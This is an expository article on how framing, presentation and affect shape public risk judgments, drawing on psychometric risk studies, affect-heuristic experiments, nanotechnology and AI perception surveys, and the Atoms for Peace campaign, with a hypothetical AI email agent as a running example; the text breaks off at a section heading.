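# How presentation and feeling shape public judgments of the risk of AI agents

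## How people judge the risk of a technology

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be. It often differs from the risk that engineers or statisticians estimate from accident records. Psychologists have studied this gap since the end of the 1960s, at first for things like cars, pesticides, handguns and power stations. People now make the same kind of judgment about AI agents (also called "agentic AI"), which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by acting on computers, accounts or machines, with little human direction. Someone might let an agent read their email, answer routine messages, book a flight with a stored card and move any meetings that clash with the flight.

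Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an AI agent takes actions such as sending messages or spending money. It often does this out of sight, so its user sees the result but little of what led to it. Agents also create risks for people who didn't choose to use them. For example, an agent that reads its user's inbox can see a confidential note from a colleague, who may not know about the agent. Hardly anyone outside the companies that build agents can inspect one, and agents have no long accident record, so most people judge the risk from what they see and hear of the product.

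Presentation is how a company or the press shows a product to the public, as distinct from what the product does. It includes the product's name, mascot, wording, demonstration and warnings, and who may use it. Framing, a narrower term, means describing the same facts in different words or with a different emphasis. For example, one person might report that an agent finished 90 of 100 tasks, and another that it failed at 10. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to a machine, in its design or in the words people use about it. Affect is the quick good or bad feeling people have when they encounter a thing or a word. Psychologists use the term affect heuristic for judging risk and benefit by that feeling, which makes what people like seem both safer and more useful to them.

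Decades of rating studies suggest that people judge a technology's risk by much more than deaths, though researchers still argue about how much more and how well the studies measure it. Whether presentation can change perceived risk depends on what people consider. If they considered little besides a rough death count, a mascot would hardly affect their judgment.

### Starr's accident data

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" with statistics. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes his method. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so past records would show which trade-offs people accept, known as revealed preferences. Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit for several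 activities and found that voluntary ones carried about 1,000 times the risk of involuntary ones with the same benefit. On that reading, a person will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from skiing as from food preservatives of equal benefit.

Voluntariness, meaning how far people choose their exposure to a risk, has remained part of the study of risk ever since. Starr's ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks has held up badly. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, used a computer to fit curves to Starr's data points. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without it, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit among the involuntary activities, compared with a power of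 1.8 among the voluntary ones. Curves with such different exponents cross, so the ratio between them is not constant.

Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while Otway and Cohen reached about $100 by another defensible method. They still thought that choice and personal control play an important part in which risks people accept, and they noted that Starr had properly qualified his results. Their more basic objection was that accident statistics record how large a risk was, but not how large people at the time thought it was.

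### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs asked people directly to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, vaccinations, smoking, handguns and nuclear power. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. Some judged each item's benefit to society, and others judged its risk of death. Those judging risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the least risky one.

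Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with data from 2013 and kept the wording as close to the original as they could. Participants rated control by how far a person could avoid death or serious injury by skill or diligence, and dread by whether people can think about the risk reasonably calmly or have great dread of it, "on the level of a gut reaction". The table gives the ends of each scale and the results of a factor analysis for both years.

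| Quality | 1 on the scale | 7 on the scale | Unknown factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediacy | immediate | delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
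| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Newness | new | old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dread | common | dread | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of variance | | | 59% | 21% | 47% | 37% |

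Factor analysis reduces many overlapping measurements to a few. The researchers first average each rating over all participants, giving a grid of 30 rows, one per hazard, and nine columns. Many columns rise and fall together. For instance, hazards rated as voluntary also tend to be rated as controllable and well known. Correlations measure this on a range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. The analyst then computes the first factor, which is the weighted sum of the nine columns that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. The second factor is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

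Each figure in the table is a loading, which is the correlation between one scale and one factor. The share of variance that a factor accounts for is the sum of its nine squared loadings divided by nine. For the unknown factor in 2013, the squares add up to 4.23, and 4.23 / 9 = 0.47.

The two factors from the 1978 study together account for 80% of the variance in the nine ratings. That figure does not measure how well the ratings predict perceived risk, although people who cite it sometimes confuse the two. The researchers named the factors by interpreting the loadings. The factor they later called "unknown" covered newness, delayed harm, involuntary exposure, and ignorance among scientists and those exposed. The dread factor in that first study mainly reflected deadliness.

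*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) extended the map to 81 hazards, including microwave ovens, saccharin, asbestos and DNA technology, and used 18 characteristics instead of nine. In the larger studies, lack of control moved to the dread factor, alongside catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, gut fear and an uneven spread of risks and benefits. Researchers now mostly use "dread" in this sense. The opposite end of the unknown factor is familiarity, or how well known, observable and understood a risk is.

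Slovic and colleagues found that dread was the most important factor. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier laypeople judged the hazard and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Experts' risk ratings followed yearly deaths much more closely than laypeople's did. When asked to estimate yearly deaths, laypeople gave figures somewhat similar to the technical estimates, so ignorance of the death toll does not by itself explain their risk ratings.

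### Accidents as warnings

A small accident can alarm people more than a large one. In a study that Slovic and colleagues recount, 21 women rated ten invented accidents. In one, a bus skidded off an icy road and 27 people died. In another, a reactor core partly melted and one person died, but no radiation escaped from the plant. The women's ratings of suffering and grief closely followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of worry, and of how much effort should go into preventing a repeat, had no relation to the number of deaths. Those ratings depended on how much people learned about the danger from the accident, and people learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice.

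An accident's signal value is how strongly people take it as a warning of worse to come, regardless of the harm it did. In a second study, 78 students rated how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as such a warning for each of 30 hazards. The average ratings correlated 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with the two combined. People therefore take a minor accident as the strongest warning when they both dread a technology and think its risks are poorly understood. The evidence comes from imagined accidents and small samples, one of them entirely students.

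Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, sought to explain why risks that experts assess as minor often arouse strong public concern and have large effects on society and the economy. They proposed that hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes that can strengthen or weaken the public's response. These processes include news coverage, official statements and talk among friends. The response then has effects of its own, such as new regulation or lost sales, which may far exceed the original damage. This conceptual framework is useful for tracing how a reaction grew, but much less useful for working out how much any one headline or warning added to it.

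### The repeat of 2013

The League's members were a fairly uniform group. In August 2013, 35 years after the 1978 study, Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same 30 items to a more mixed group of Americans. They recruited 83 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $3 each for about 90 minutes' work. They excluded eight who clearly hadn't read the instructions. Of the other 75, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits, and all of them rated the nine qualities.

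The ranking of perceived risks had barely changed since 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of ranks. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were among the highest. The analysis again produced two factors, which this time explained 84% of the variance, but the balance had shifted towards dread, which now included lack of control and, to a slightly lesser extent, involuntary exposure. The authors warn that both samples are too small to compare the two factor analyses numerically, so the shift is an impression from the loadings.

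When the researchers predicted perceived risk from the two factors, more dread went with higher perceived risk, and more of the unknown went with lower perceived risk, by about the same amount. This doesn't fit well with the common summary that people fear whatever is unfamiliar. Many of the hazards that seemed riskiest in 2013 were old and well understood, such as handguns, smoking and police work. The unknown factor also combines qualities that relate to perceived risk in opposite ways. With all nine scales in a single equation, perceived risk was higher for newer hazards, and also for hazards whose dangers are known precisely to the people exposed. With nine overlapping predictors and only 30 hazards, these two estimates are unstable, and probably neither should carry much weight on its own. Still, these results are reason to doubt any simple rule that a technology will seem safe once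 it seems familiar.

A technology's position on the map can change without a matching change in its safety. Vaccinations had risen on both factors since 1978, although Fox-Glassman and Weber note that vaccines had become safer and more effective. Participants rated the risks of vaccination as fairly well known to science (2.68, where 1 is "known precisely") but much less well known to the people who receive vaccines (4.27). This gap of 1.59 points was more than twice the average of about 0.6 across the 30 items. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that the cause is the loud public argument over vaccines, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

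People who see a risk as high do not always want it reduced. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet participants on average considered that risk about acceptable. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions for hazards they saw as riskier. By 2013, that correlation was weak and no longer statistically significant.

### What averaging hides

The main criticism of the approach starts from the fact that almost all these numbers are averages across people. In an invented example that shows the problem, four people rate three hazards on seven-point scales for dread and for risk.

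| | Scooter | Ferry | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | dread 4, risk 4 | dread 5, risk 3 | dread 4, risk 6 |
| Ben | dread 4, risk 2 | dread 3, risk 5 | dread 4, risk 4 |
| Cara | dread 2, risk 4 | dread 3, risk 3 | dread 6, risk 6 |
| Dev | dread 2, risk 2 | dread 5, risk 5 | dread 6, risk 4 |
| Average | dread 3, risk 3 | dread 4, risk 4 | dread 5, risk 5 |

The averages fall on a straight line. Their correlation is 1, and since the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, dread appears to explain 100% of perceived risk. Across the twelve individual pairs, the correlation is only 0.4, so dread explains 16%. Within any one hazard, the correlation is zero. Ana and Ben, for example, dread the scooter equally but disagree about its risk. Averaging cancels out the disagreements among the four people and keeps only the differences among the three hazards.

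In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) reported that the psychometric model, the usual name for this approach of scales and factors, explains only around 20% of the variance in raw ratings. He proposed a model that uses a person's attitude to the thing, their general sensitivity to risk and their specific fears, and reported that it seemed to explain well over 30–40%. In a later paper, he wrote that the many replications prove little about the psychometric model's validity because nearly all of them used the same misleading method. He also wrote that novelty has little influence on risk perception.

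Slovic and colleagues, who founded this approach, found that dread and severity were much more weakly related to perceived risk when they compared individual people instead of hazards. They reanalysed ratings by 95 laypeople: members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, members of a business club, and students. Across the average ratings for 30 hazards, dread correlated 0.68 with perceived risk. When they took one hazard at a time and compared the people who had rated it, the correlation averaged 0.19. For severity, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Voluntariness had almost no correlation with perceived risk either across hazards (−0.05) or across people (−0.08). This counts against reading Starr as showing that chosen risks *seem* smaller. Starr was writing about which risks people accept, and acceptance may well depend on choice even where perceived risk does not.

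Slovic and colleagues have a decent reply to the criticism. They pointed out that correlations among individuals can be low even if the theory is right, because careless answers no longer cancel out, some people avoid the ends of a scale while others favour them, and a quality that everyone rates the same cannot correlate with anything across people. They cite a 1982 study in which Gardner and colleagues sought out people who disagreed about nuclear power. The 367 respondents included environmentalists, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers, and many of the familiar relationships reappeared.

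Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, found another flaw in the comparison. Most researchers who stopped averaging had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. In the invented example, the first change lowers the figure from 1 to 0.4, and the second lowers it from 0.4 to 0. Using ratings collected in Santiago, Chile, Bronfman and colleagues measured the two effects separately and found that each change lowers the explanatory power by a similar amount. An earlier study of environmental hazards, *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, in which 30 laypeople each rated 34 hazards, had already found that working with individual ratings causes a much smaller loss than critics often report.

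The map describes fairly well which technologies a population finds riskier than others, but it explains little about why one person fears a given technology and a neighbour does not. Because it rests entirely on correlations, it also cannot show that making a technology seem more or less dreadful or familiar would change how risky people think it is. Researchers can test that only with experiments in which different people see the same thing presented in different ways.

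### Two factors, or more, or fewer

Studies do not always find the same two factors, dread and the unknown, either. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) uses three sets of American survey data to examine four risks: COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences always formed one group, and the public's and scientists' ignorance of the risk always formed another. For two of the four risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Those two qualities had already moved from the unknown factor in 1978 to the dread factor in later studies. It seems safer to treat choice and control as separate questions than to include them in either factor.

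A much larger set of ratings raises different doubts about the two factors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on the same nine qualities. Two components again explained almost 80% of the variance. However, the first, which mixed dread with newness and lack of knowledge, explained most of that, and the second added only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The nine ratings still predicted 81.8% of the variance in average perceived risk when tested on risks not used to fit the model. Because these are also averages, the result does not resolve Sjöberg's objection, but it does suggest that the nine questions remain useful whether or not the two-factor account is right.

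### One email agent, two presentations

Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, questioned the early maps' assumption that the qualities are inherent attributes of the risk. Some qualities clearly depend more than others on the person judging, and a hypothetical agent that reads incoming email, writes and sends replies, and files the rest may help to show which. A company releases the same program in two ways. One release is "Pip", with a cartoon bird, a cheerful video of an emptying inbox and a button that lets anyone switch it on. The other is the "Autonomous Correspondence System", with a long warning about fraud and leaks, a demonstration in which it sends forty messages unattended, and a rule that only approved employers may have it.

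The ratings below are invented. To make the table easier to read, 7 is always the end of the scale named in the first column, so two of the original scales are reversed.

| Quality | Pip | Autonomous Correspondence System | What presentation can alter | What depends on the system and its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 2 | 5 | Who may switch it on, and whether anyone but the user comes to mind | Whose messages it reads and answers |
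| Delayed harm | 4 | 4 | Little | Whether errors show at once or a leak surfaces months later |
| Unknown to those exposed | 5 | 3 | Warnings and plain descriptions | Whether people can see what it has done |
| Unknown to science | 4 | 5 | The impression of how well experts understand it | The research and testing behind it |
| Uncontrollable | 2 | 5 | Talk of a helper or of autonomy | Approval steps, spending limits, an off switch |
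| New | 3 | 6 | Comparison with a mail filter, or a launch as the first of its kind | How long people have used such systems |
| Many harmed at once | 2 | 5 | The accidents that people hear about | How many copies share one flaw |
| Dread | 2 | 5 | Name, mascot, tone and warnings | The harm it could do, as far as people know of it |
| Fatal | 1 | 1 | Little | What the accounts it can reach control |

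Presentation can change dread more than any other quality, because dread is a feeling. It hardly changes judgments of fatality. The 1978 scales' question about death also fits this case poorly, because an email agent is more likely to make someone lose money, privacy or a job. The warning on the second version could have opposing effects, because people who read it know more about the risk but may also dread it more.

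People can misjudge how voluntary a risk is and how much control they have over it. Even if the user pressed the button freely, a client who gets Pip's replies has chosen nothing, and a rater who thinks only of the user will miss that. If the company changed the system so that the user had to approve every message before it went out, people would have good reason to feel more in control. The cartoon bird might also make them feel more in control, even though the agent would still be sending mail that nobody had checked.

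## Experiments on feelings, benefit and risk

In Starr's accident data, risk rose with benefit. We would expect this because governments would probably ban a technology that is dangerous and almost useless. Among four technologies, one for each combination of high or low benefit with high or low risk, the correlation between benefit and risk is zero. If the one with high risk and low benefit is banned, the correlation rises to 0.5. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue similarly that risk and benefit tend to go together in the world.

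In the 1978 study of 30 hazards and several later ones, the more beneficial people thought something was, the less risky they thought it was. People tend to see smoking, alcohol and food additives as very risky and not very useful, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very useful and not very risky. In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic linked this pattern to how much people liked an activity. Those who liked it tended to judge its risk as low and its benefit as high, and those who disliked it did the reverse. The idea of the affect heuristic grew out of this finding.

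Part of the pattern is accurate, since cigarettes kill people and have few benefits. Comparing different people's opinions of the same thing is more informative. If the affect heuristic is right, people who like mobile phones will rate them as both safer and more useful than people who dislike them do.

### Ratings against a deadline

Finucane and colleagues first tested whether the inverse relation gets stronger when people have less time to think. Weighing pros and cons takes time, but a feeling comes almost at once, so people in a hurry should rely more on feeling.

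The participants were 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia. Each student rated 23 items, including cars, pesticides, surfing and nuclear power plants, for risk to Australian society and separately for benefit, on seven-point scales. Twenty-eight students, chosen at random, had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the other 26 had no time limit. When the time on an on-screen clock ran out, the computer beeped until the student clicked. The deadline cut the total time by only about a fifth.

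| Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit | Deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, all 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Average ratings, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Within one person, across 21 items (mean) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Within one item, across people (mean) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, but the first three are small. The researchers describe the third as only approaching statistical significance, even on a test for a difference in one direction.

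The last row is the best evidence, because it compares people's opinions of the same item. Students with a deadline who saw more benefit in alcoholic drinks strongly tended to see less risk in them (a correlation of −0.71), while there was almost no correlation among students without a deadline (0.07). The correlation was more negative under the deadline for 19 of the 23 items, but the difference was significant for only five of them. All these figures are imprecise, because each group had fewer than 30 people.

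Australian students who could take their time showed almost no inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit within individual items, whereas earlier American studies had found a stronger one for many items. Finucane and colleagues suggest that the American participants were hurrying through a long questionnaire, or that Australians see the hazards differently.

### Changing one judgment to move the other

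In their other experiment, Finucane and colleagues tried to change people's judgment of either risk or benefit and checked whether the other judgment changed too. They asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student received one kind of text for all three technologies, describing either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit.

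The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, covered its independence from imported oil and its almost unlimited supply, and left out safety. The low-risk text covered the industry's safety record and the federal regulators stationed at every plant, and left out the uses of the electricity. If people judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling, good news about either should improve both judgments.

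Students who read the low-risk text lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02. For each of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the researchers calculated how far the average risk and benefit ratings had moved, relative to their sampling error. The changes in risk and benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.75. The low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives were exceptions to this inverse relationship.

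As in the rating studies, the pattern was much less consistent in individual students than in the averages. The 219 students each read three texts, and in only half of those 657 readings did the judgment the text was about move in the intended direction. Within that half, the other judgment moved as predicted in 45% of readings, stayed the same in 31% and moved the wrong way in 23%. Both judgments moved as predicted in only about 23% of all readings.

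Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, using the original texts and 1,552 participants, half recruited in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance and excluded people who guessed the hypothesis. The correlation across the 12 combinations was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The table shows the average change in the judgment that each participant's text left out.

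| Text | Judgment it left out | Change predicted by the affect heuristic | Average change, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

After adjustment for people's first ratings, the "high" and "low" texts produced a difference of 2.56 points on the judgment they were about and 1.15 points on the other, so a little under half of the effect carried over.

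The low-benefit texts considerably lowered readers' benefit ratings but again did not raise their risk ratings. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not stir much feeling. That seems plausible for the text on natural gas, which explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

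### Feeling or reasoning

The replication makes it fairly certain that information about benefit can change judgments of risk, and that information about risk can change judgments of benefit, but much less certain that feelings cause the change. People who are asked about risk might work out whether the technology is good or bad on balance, and answer with that. Or they might infer risk from benefit, or benefit from risk. For example, a reader who learns that nuclear power already supplies a substantial share of American electricity could reason that the country wouldn't rely on it so heavily if it were very dangerous.

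Finucane and colleagues underestimated what people can infer when they argued that a purely reasoning person would have no grounds to change their judgment of whichever the text left out, risk or benefit. For instance, a reader who learns that federal regulators are present at every plant might conclude that the government considers nuclear power worth the trouble.

The deadline experiment is better evidence that feeling shapes these judgments. If people's careful weighing produced the inverse relation between judged risk and benefit, rushing them should have weakened it, but it became stronger. However, a rushed person could use a quick rule such as "useful things are usually safe" without feeling anything. Efendic and colleagues raise an even simpler possibility, that people take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

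They also checked whether the change in one judgment statistically accounted for the change in the other, as it should if people infer one from the other. It did to a significant extent, but a shared feeling that moved both judgments would produce much the same result. The low-benefit texts don't settle the question either. Bad news about benefit should make people like a technology less and so judge it riskier, but someone who answers with an overall balance of benefit and risk should also call it riskier. The affect account can explain why this prediction failed if those texts aroused hardly any feeling, but neither study measured how people felt about the technologies.

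A better test would change people's feelings without telling them anything about the hazard. Efendic and colleagues describe an experiment from 2006 in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised perceived risk, but such photographs also remind people what a flood can do. Västfjäll and colleagues reported in 2014 that a bad mood unrelated to the hazard strengthened the inverse relation. This result is harder to explain by reasoning, because such a mood contains no information about the hazard.

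Efendic and colleagues asked their American participants about their mood and found a slightly stronger inverse relation among those who felt *more* pleasant. They only measured mood, and few of their participants felt bad, so the two results may not conflict. Feelings probably play some part, but how large a part is unclear from these studies.

On either account, an advertisement about the hours an AI agent saves could make the agent seem safer without mentioning safety. The affect account also predicts that a likeable cartoon bird would make the agent seem safer, though someone who was only reasoning would learn very little from the bird.

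### Balanced information about nanotechnology

The experiments on nuclear power, gas and preservatives used one-sided texts about technologies that people already knew. Nanotechnology, making things at the scale of atoms and molecules, was new to most Americans in 2006. In polls, the few who had heard a lot about it viewed it most favourably. Some commentators concluded that everyone else would come to like it as they learned more, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis.

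Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this on 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 350 also read two paragraphs, one on benefits and one on risks. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better treatments for disease. The risks included harm from breathing in some nanomaterials, and invisible monitoring devices that might threaten privacy. Everyone then judged whether the risks or the benefits would be slightly or much greater, on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

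The researchers compared separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading something may change their answer to appear open-minded. That could have happened in the experiments with one-sided texts, where participants rated everything twice.

Kahan and colleagues also measured two sets of values. Individualists favour markets and private choice, whereas communitarians tend to see business as unrestrained self-interest. Hierarchs tend to take claims that a technology is dangerous as attacks on people in authority, and egalitarians tend to resent industry as a source of inequality. They expected the same balanced information to make individualists and hierarchs more favourable towards the technology, and communitarians and egalitarians less favourable.

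| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The overall average barely differed between the two conditions, but egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists differed more when they received the information. Without it, egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 points more favourable than hierarchical individualists, and with it they were 0.24 points less favourable. Kahan and colleagues say that the results strongly confirmed their prediction. That seems overstated, because the differences are small, the group that received the information was fairly small, and the contrast between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant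 only by a loose standard.

Their case against the familiarity hypothesis is stronger. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who weren't. But the familiar group also worried less about nuclear power, genetically modified food, private gun ownership and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have made them less worried about mad cow disease, so it is more likely that some people are both relaxed about risks in general and inclined to read about new technology. Men, people with more education and people with more individualistic values were all more likely to be familiar with nanotechnology. Among people who had heard little or nothing about it, the average score was 2.51 whether or not they received the balanced information.

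*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the paper on the experiment in *Nature Nanotechnology*, likewise reports no support for the familiarity hypothesis. Reading two paragraphs is very different from using a product for years, so the experiment cannot rule out that direct experience reassures people. It does undermine the idea that people will all become calmer once given the facts.

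Kahan, Slovic and colleagues note in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that the public readily forms opinions about nanotechnology despite knowing little about it. In the 2006 data, only 13% of people who were unfamiliar with nanotechnology and had read just a definition of it were unsure whether its risks or benefits would be greater.

### How the public and experts rate AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied the rating approach to AI in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short statements on what AI might do or become within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value (how positive or negative the development would be).

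*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. On a scale where 0 is neutral, their average ratings were +34.7% for risk, −5.2% for benefit and −19.7% for overall value. The statements they rated riskiest concerned misuse by criminals, supervision of private life and AI determining warfare. They did not rate the more likely scenarios as significantly more or less risky, useful or positive.

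The inverse relation appeared again, with a correlation of −0.52 between risk and benefit across the 71 statements. To separate their contributions to overall value, the researchers fitted an equation to the average ratings. Leaving out a small interaction term that was not significant, it is:

value = 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit

All three ratings are proportions here, so +34.7% is 0.347. If the benefit rating stays the same, a risk rating 10 percentage points higher lowers the overall value given by the equation by about 5 points, while an extra 10 points of benefit raises it by about 7. Risk has about 73% of the weight of benefit.

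Brauner and colleagues used the same 71 statements and report that the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while experts gave it a third as much. The public's exact ratio probably depends on the method of analysis, but benefit has more weight than risk in both papers.

The equation explains 96.5% of the variance in value across the 71 statement averages. Each average is based on roughly 230 people, so the figure does not measure how well the equation would predict one person's opinion of AI.

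The questions also overlap. Benefit and overall value correlated 0.90, which is unsurprising when one scale runs from useless to useful and the other from negative to positive. The survey also asked about harm to society, but the researchers dropped those answers because they correlated 0.93 with the answers about personal risk. A general good or bad impression of each statement may have influenced all of these answers. That would fit the affect heuristic, but a survey like this cannot show that the impression came first.

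Two of the statements could describe the same email agent, because an agent that answers someone's messages has to read them. Participants rated the overall value of "supports me as a helper in my tasks" at +17.6% and that of "supervises our private life" at −50.6%. However, they were judging two separate possibilities, so the gap does not measure the effect of rewording.

The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them. A later version of the comparison, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. The nanotechnology experiment gives a reason not to assume that people stop worrying about AI once they understand it. People who already like AI are probably more likely to become AI researchers, which could explain some of the difference.

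Studies of the general public have also had mixed results on how knowledge of AI relates to people's views of it. Brauner and colleagues cite two from 2024, one in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see greater risks in AI.

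## Nuclear power and the effect of dread

Before nuclear power became the standard example of a dreaded technology, the American government spent years presenting it as a friend. This history is a test of whether friendly presentation can remove dread, though only a rough one, because bomb tests, accidents and the price of electricity also affected opinion in those years.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, eight years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would use atomic energy "for the benefit of all mankind". The publicity campaign that followed was called Atoms for Peace. In Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power*, the historian Jacob Hamblin writes that officials conceived the campaign as psychological warfare and had no real peaceful programme ready when they launched it. The campaign gave the United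 States something positive to offer while disarmament was making no progress.

The campaign tried to link the atom with health, plenty and peace. A sympathetic reporter at *The New York Times* wrote about the atom's promise for medicine and farming. General Dynamics, a company that built submarines, commissioned elegant, abstract posters with the words "Atoms for Peace" in several languages. Walt Disney's studio produced *Our Friend the Atom*, a television programme broadcast in 1957, and a book of the same name. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, 22 Disney artists illustrated the book.

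The programme's presenter told the story of a fisherman who frees a genie from a vessel. The genie first threatens to kill, but people harness it and it grants three wishes: power, food and health, and lasting peace. The story presents the atom as a danger that people bring under control. In the terms of the rating studies, it was an attempt to lower dread by making the risk seem controllable. Disney himself showed viewers a model of the first nuclear-powered submarine without mentioning that it was a warship. The publicity also encouraged businesses to buy copies of the film for schools.

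Few Americans seem to have feared nuclear power plants in those years. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history by the American nuclear regulator's official historian, cites a February 1956 poll in which 69% of people had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community and 20% expressed concern. In a 1960 telephone survey, 64% of responses were in favour of using atomic power to produce electricity and 6% were against. These polls cannot show that the campaign caused this lack of fear, because they don't compare people who had seen it with people who hadn't, and the first also predates Disney's programme. Most people also had no experience of nuclear power, since only six fairly small private plants supplied the grid even in 1962.

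Opinion changed more visibly in Japan, where outrage at American bomb tests in 1954 gave way to support for peaceful atomic energy by the middle of the decade. American officials took the credit, but a rich Japanese newspaper owner was also promoting it. In 1955, he welcomed the head of General Dynamics almost like a head of state.

In the United States, a public debate about fallout from bomb tests made people worry about low doses of radiation, and Walker traces later opposition to reactors partly to that debate. After two decades of publicity for the peaceful atom, many people still associated power plants with bombs. In a 1975 poll, 39% of Americans believed that a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", and 24% thought it could not. A reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, because only about 3% of the uranium in its fuel is the fissionable form, and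 a uranium bomb needs 80% or more.

Most people still supported nuclear power. In August 1975, 63% favoured expanding it and 19% opposed expansion. In June 1976, 71% considered it important to build more plants, while 40% wanted existing ones to cut back until the government imposed stricter safety rules. Those two figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of people must have wanted more plants despite worrying about the safety of existing ones.

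### What people feared

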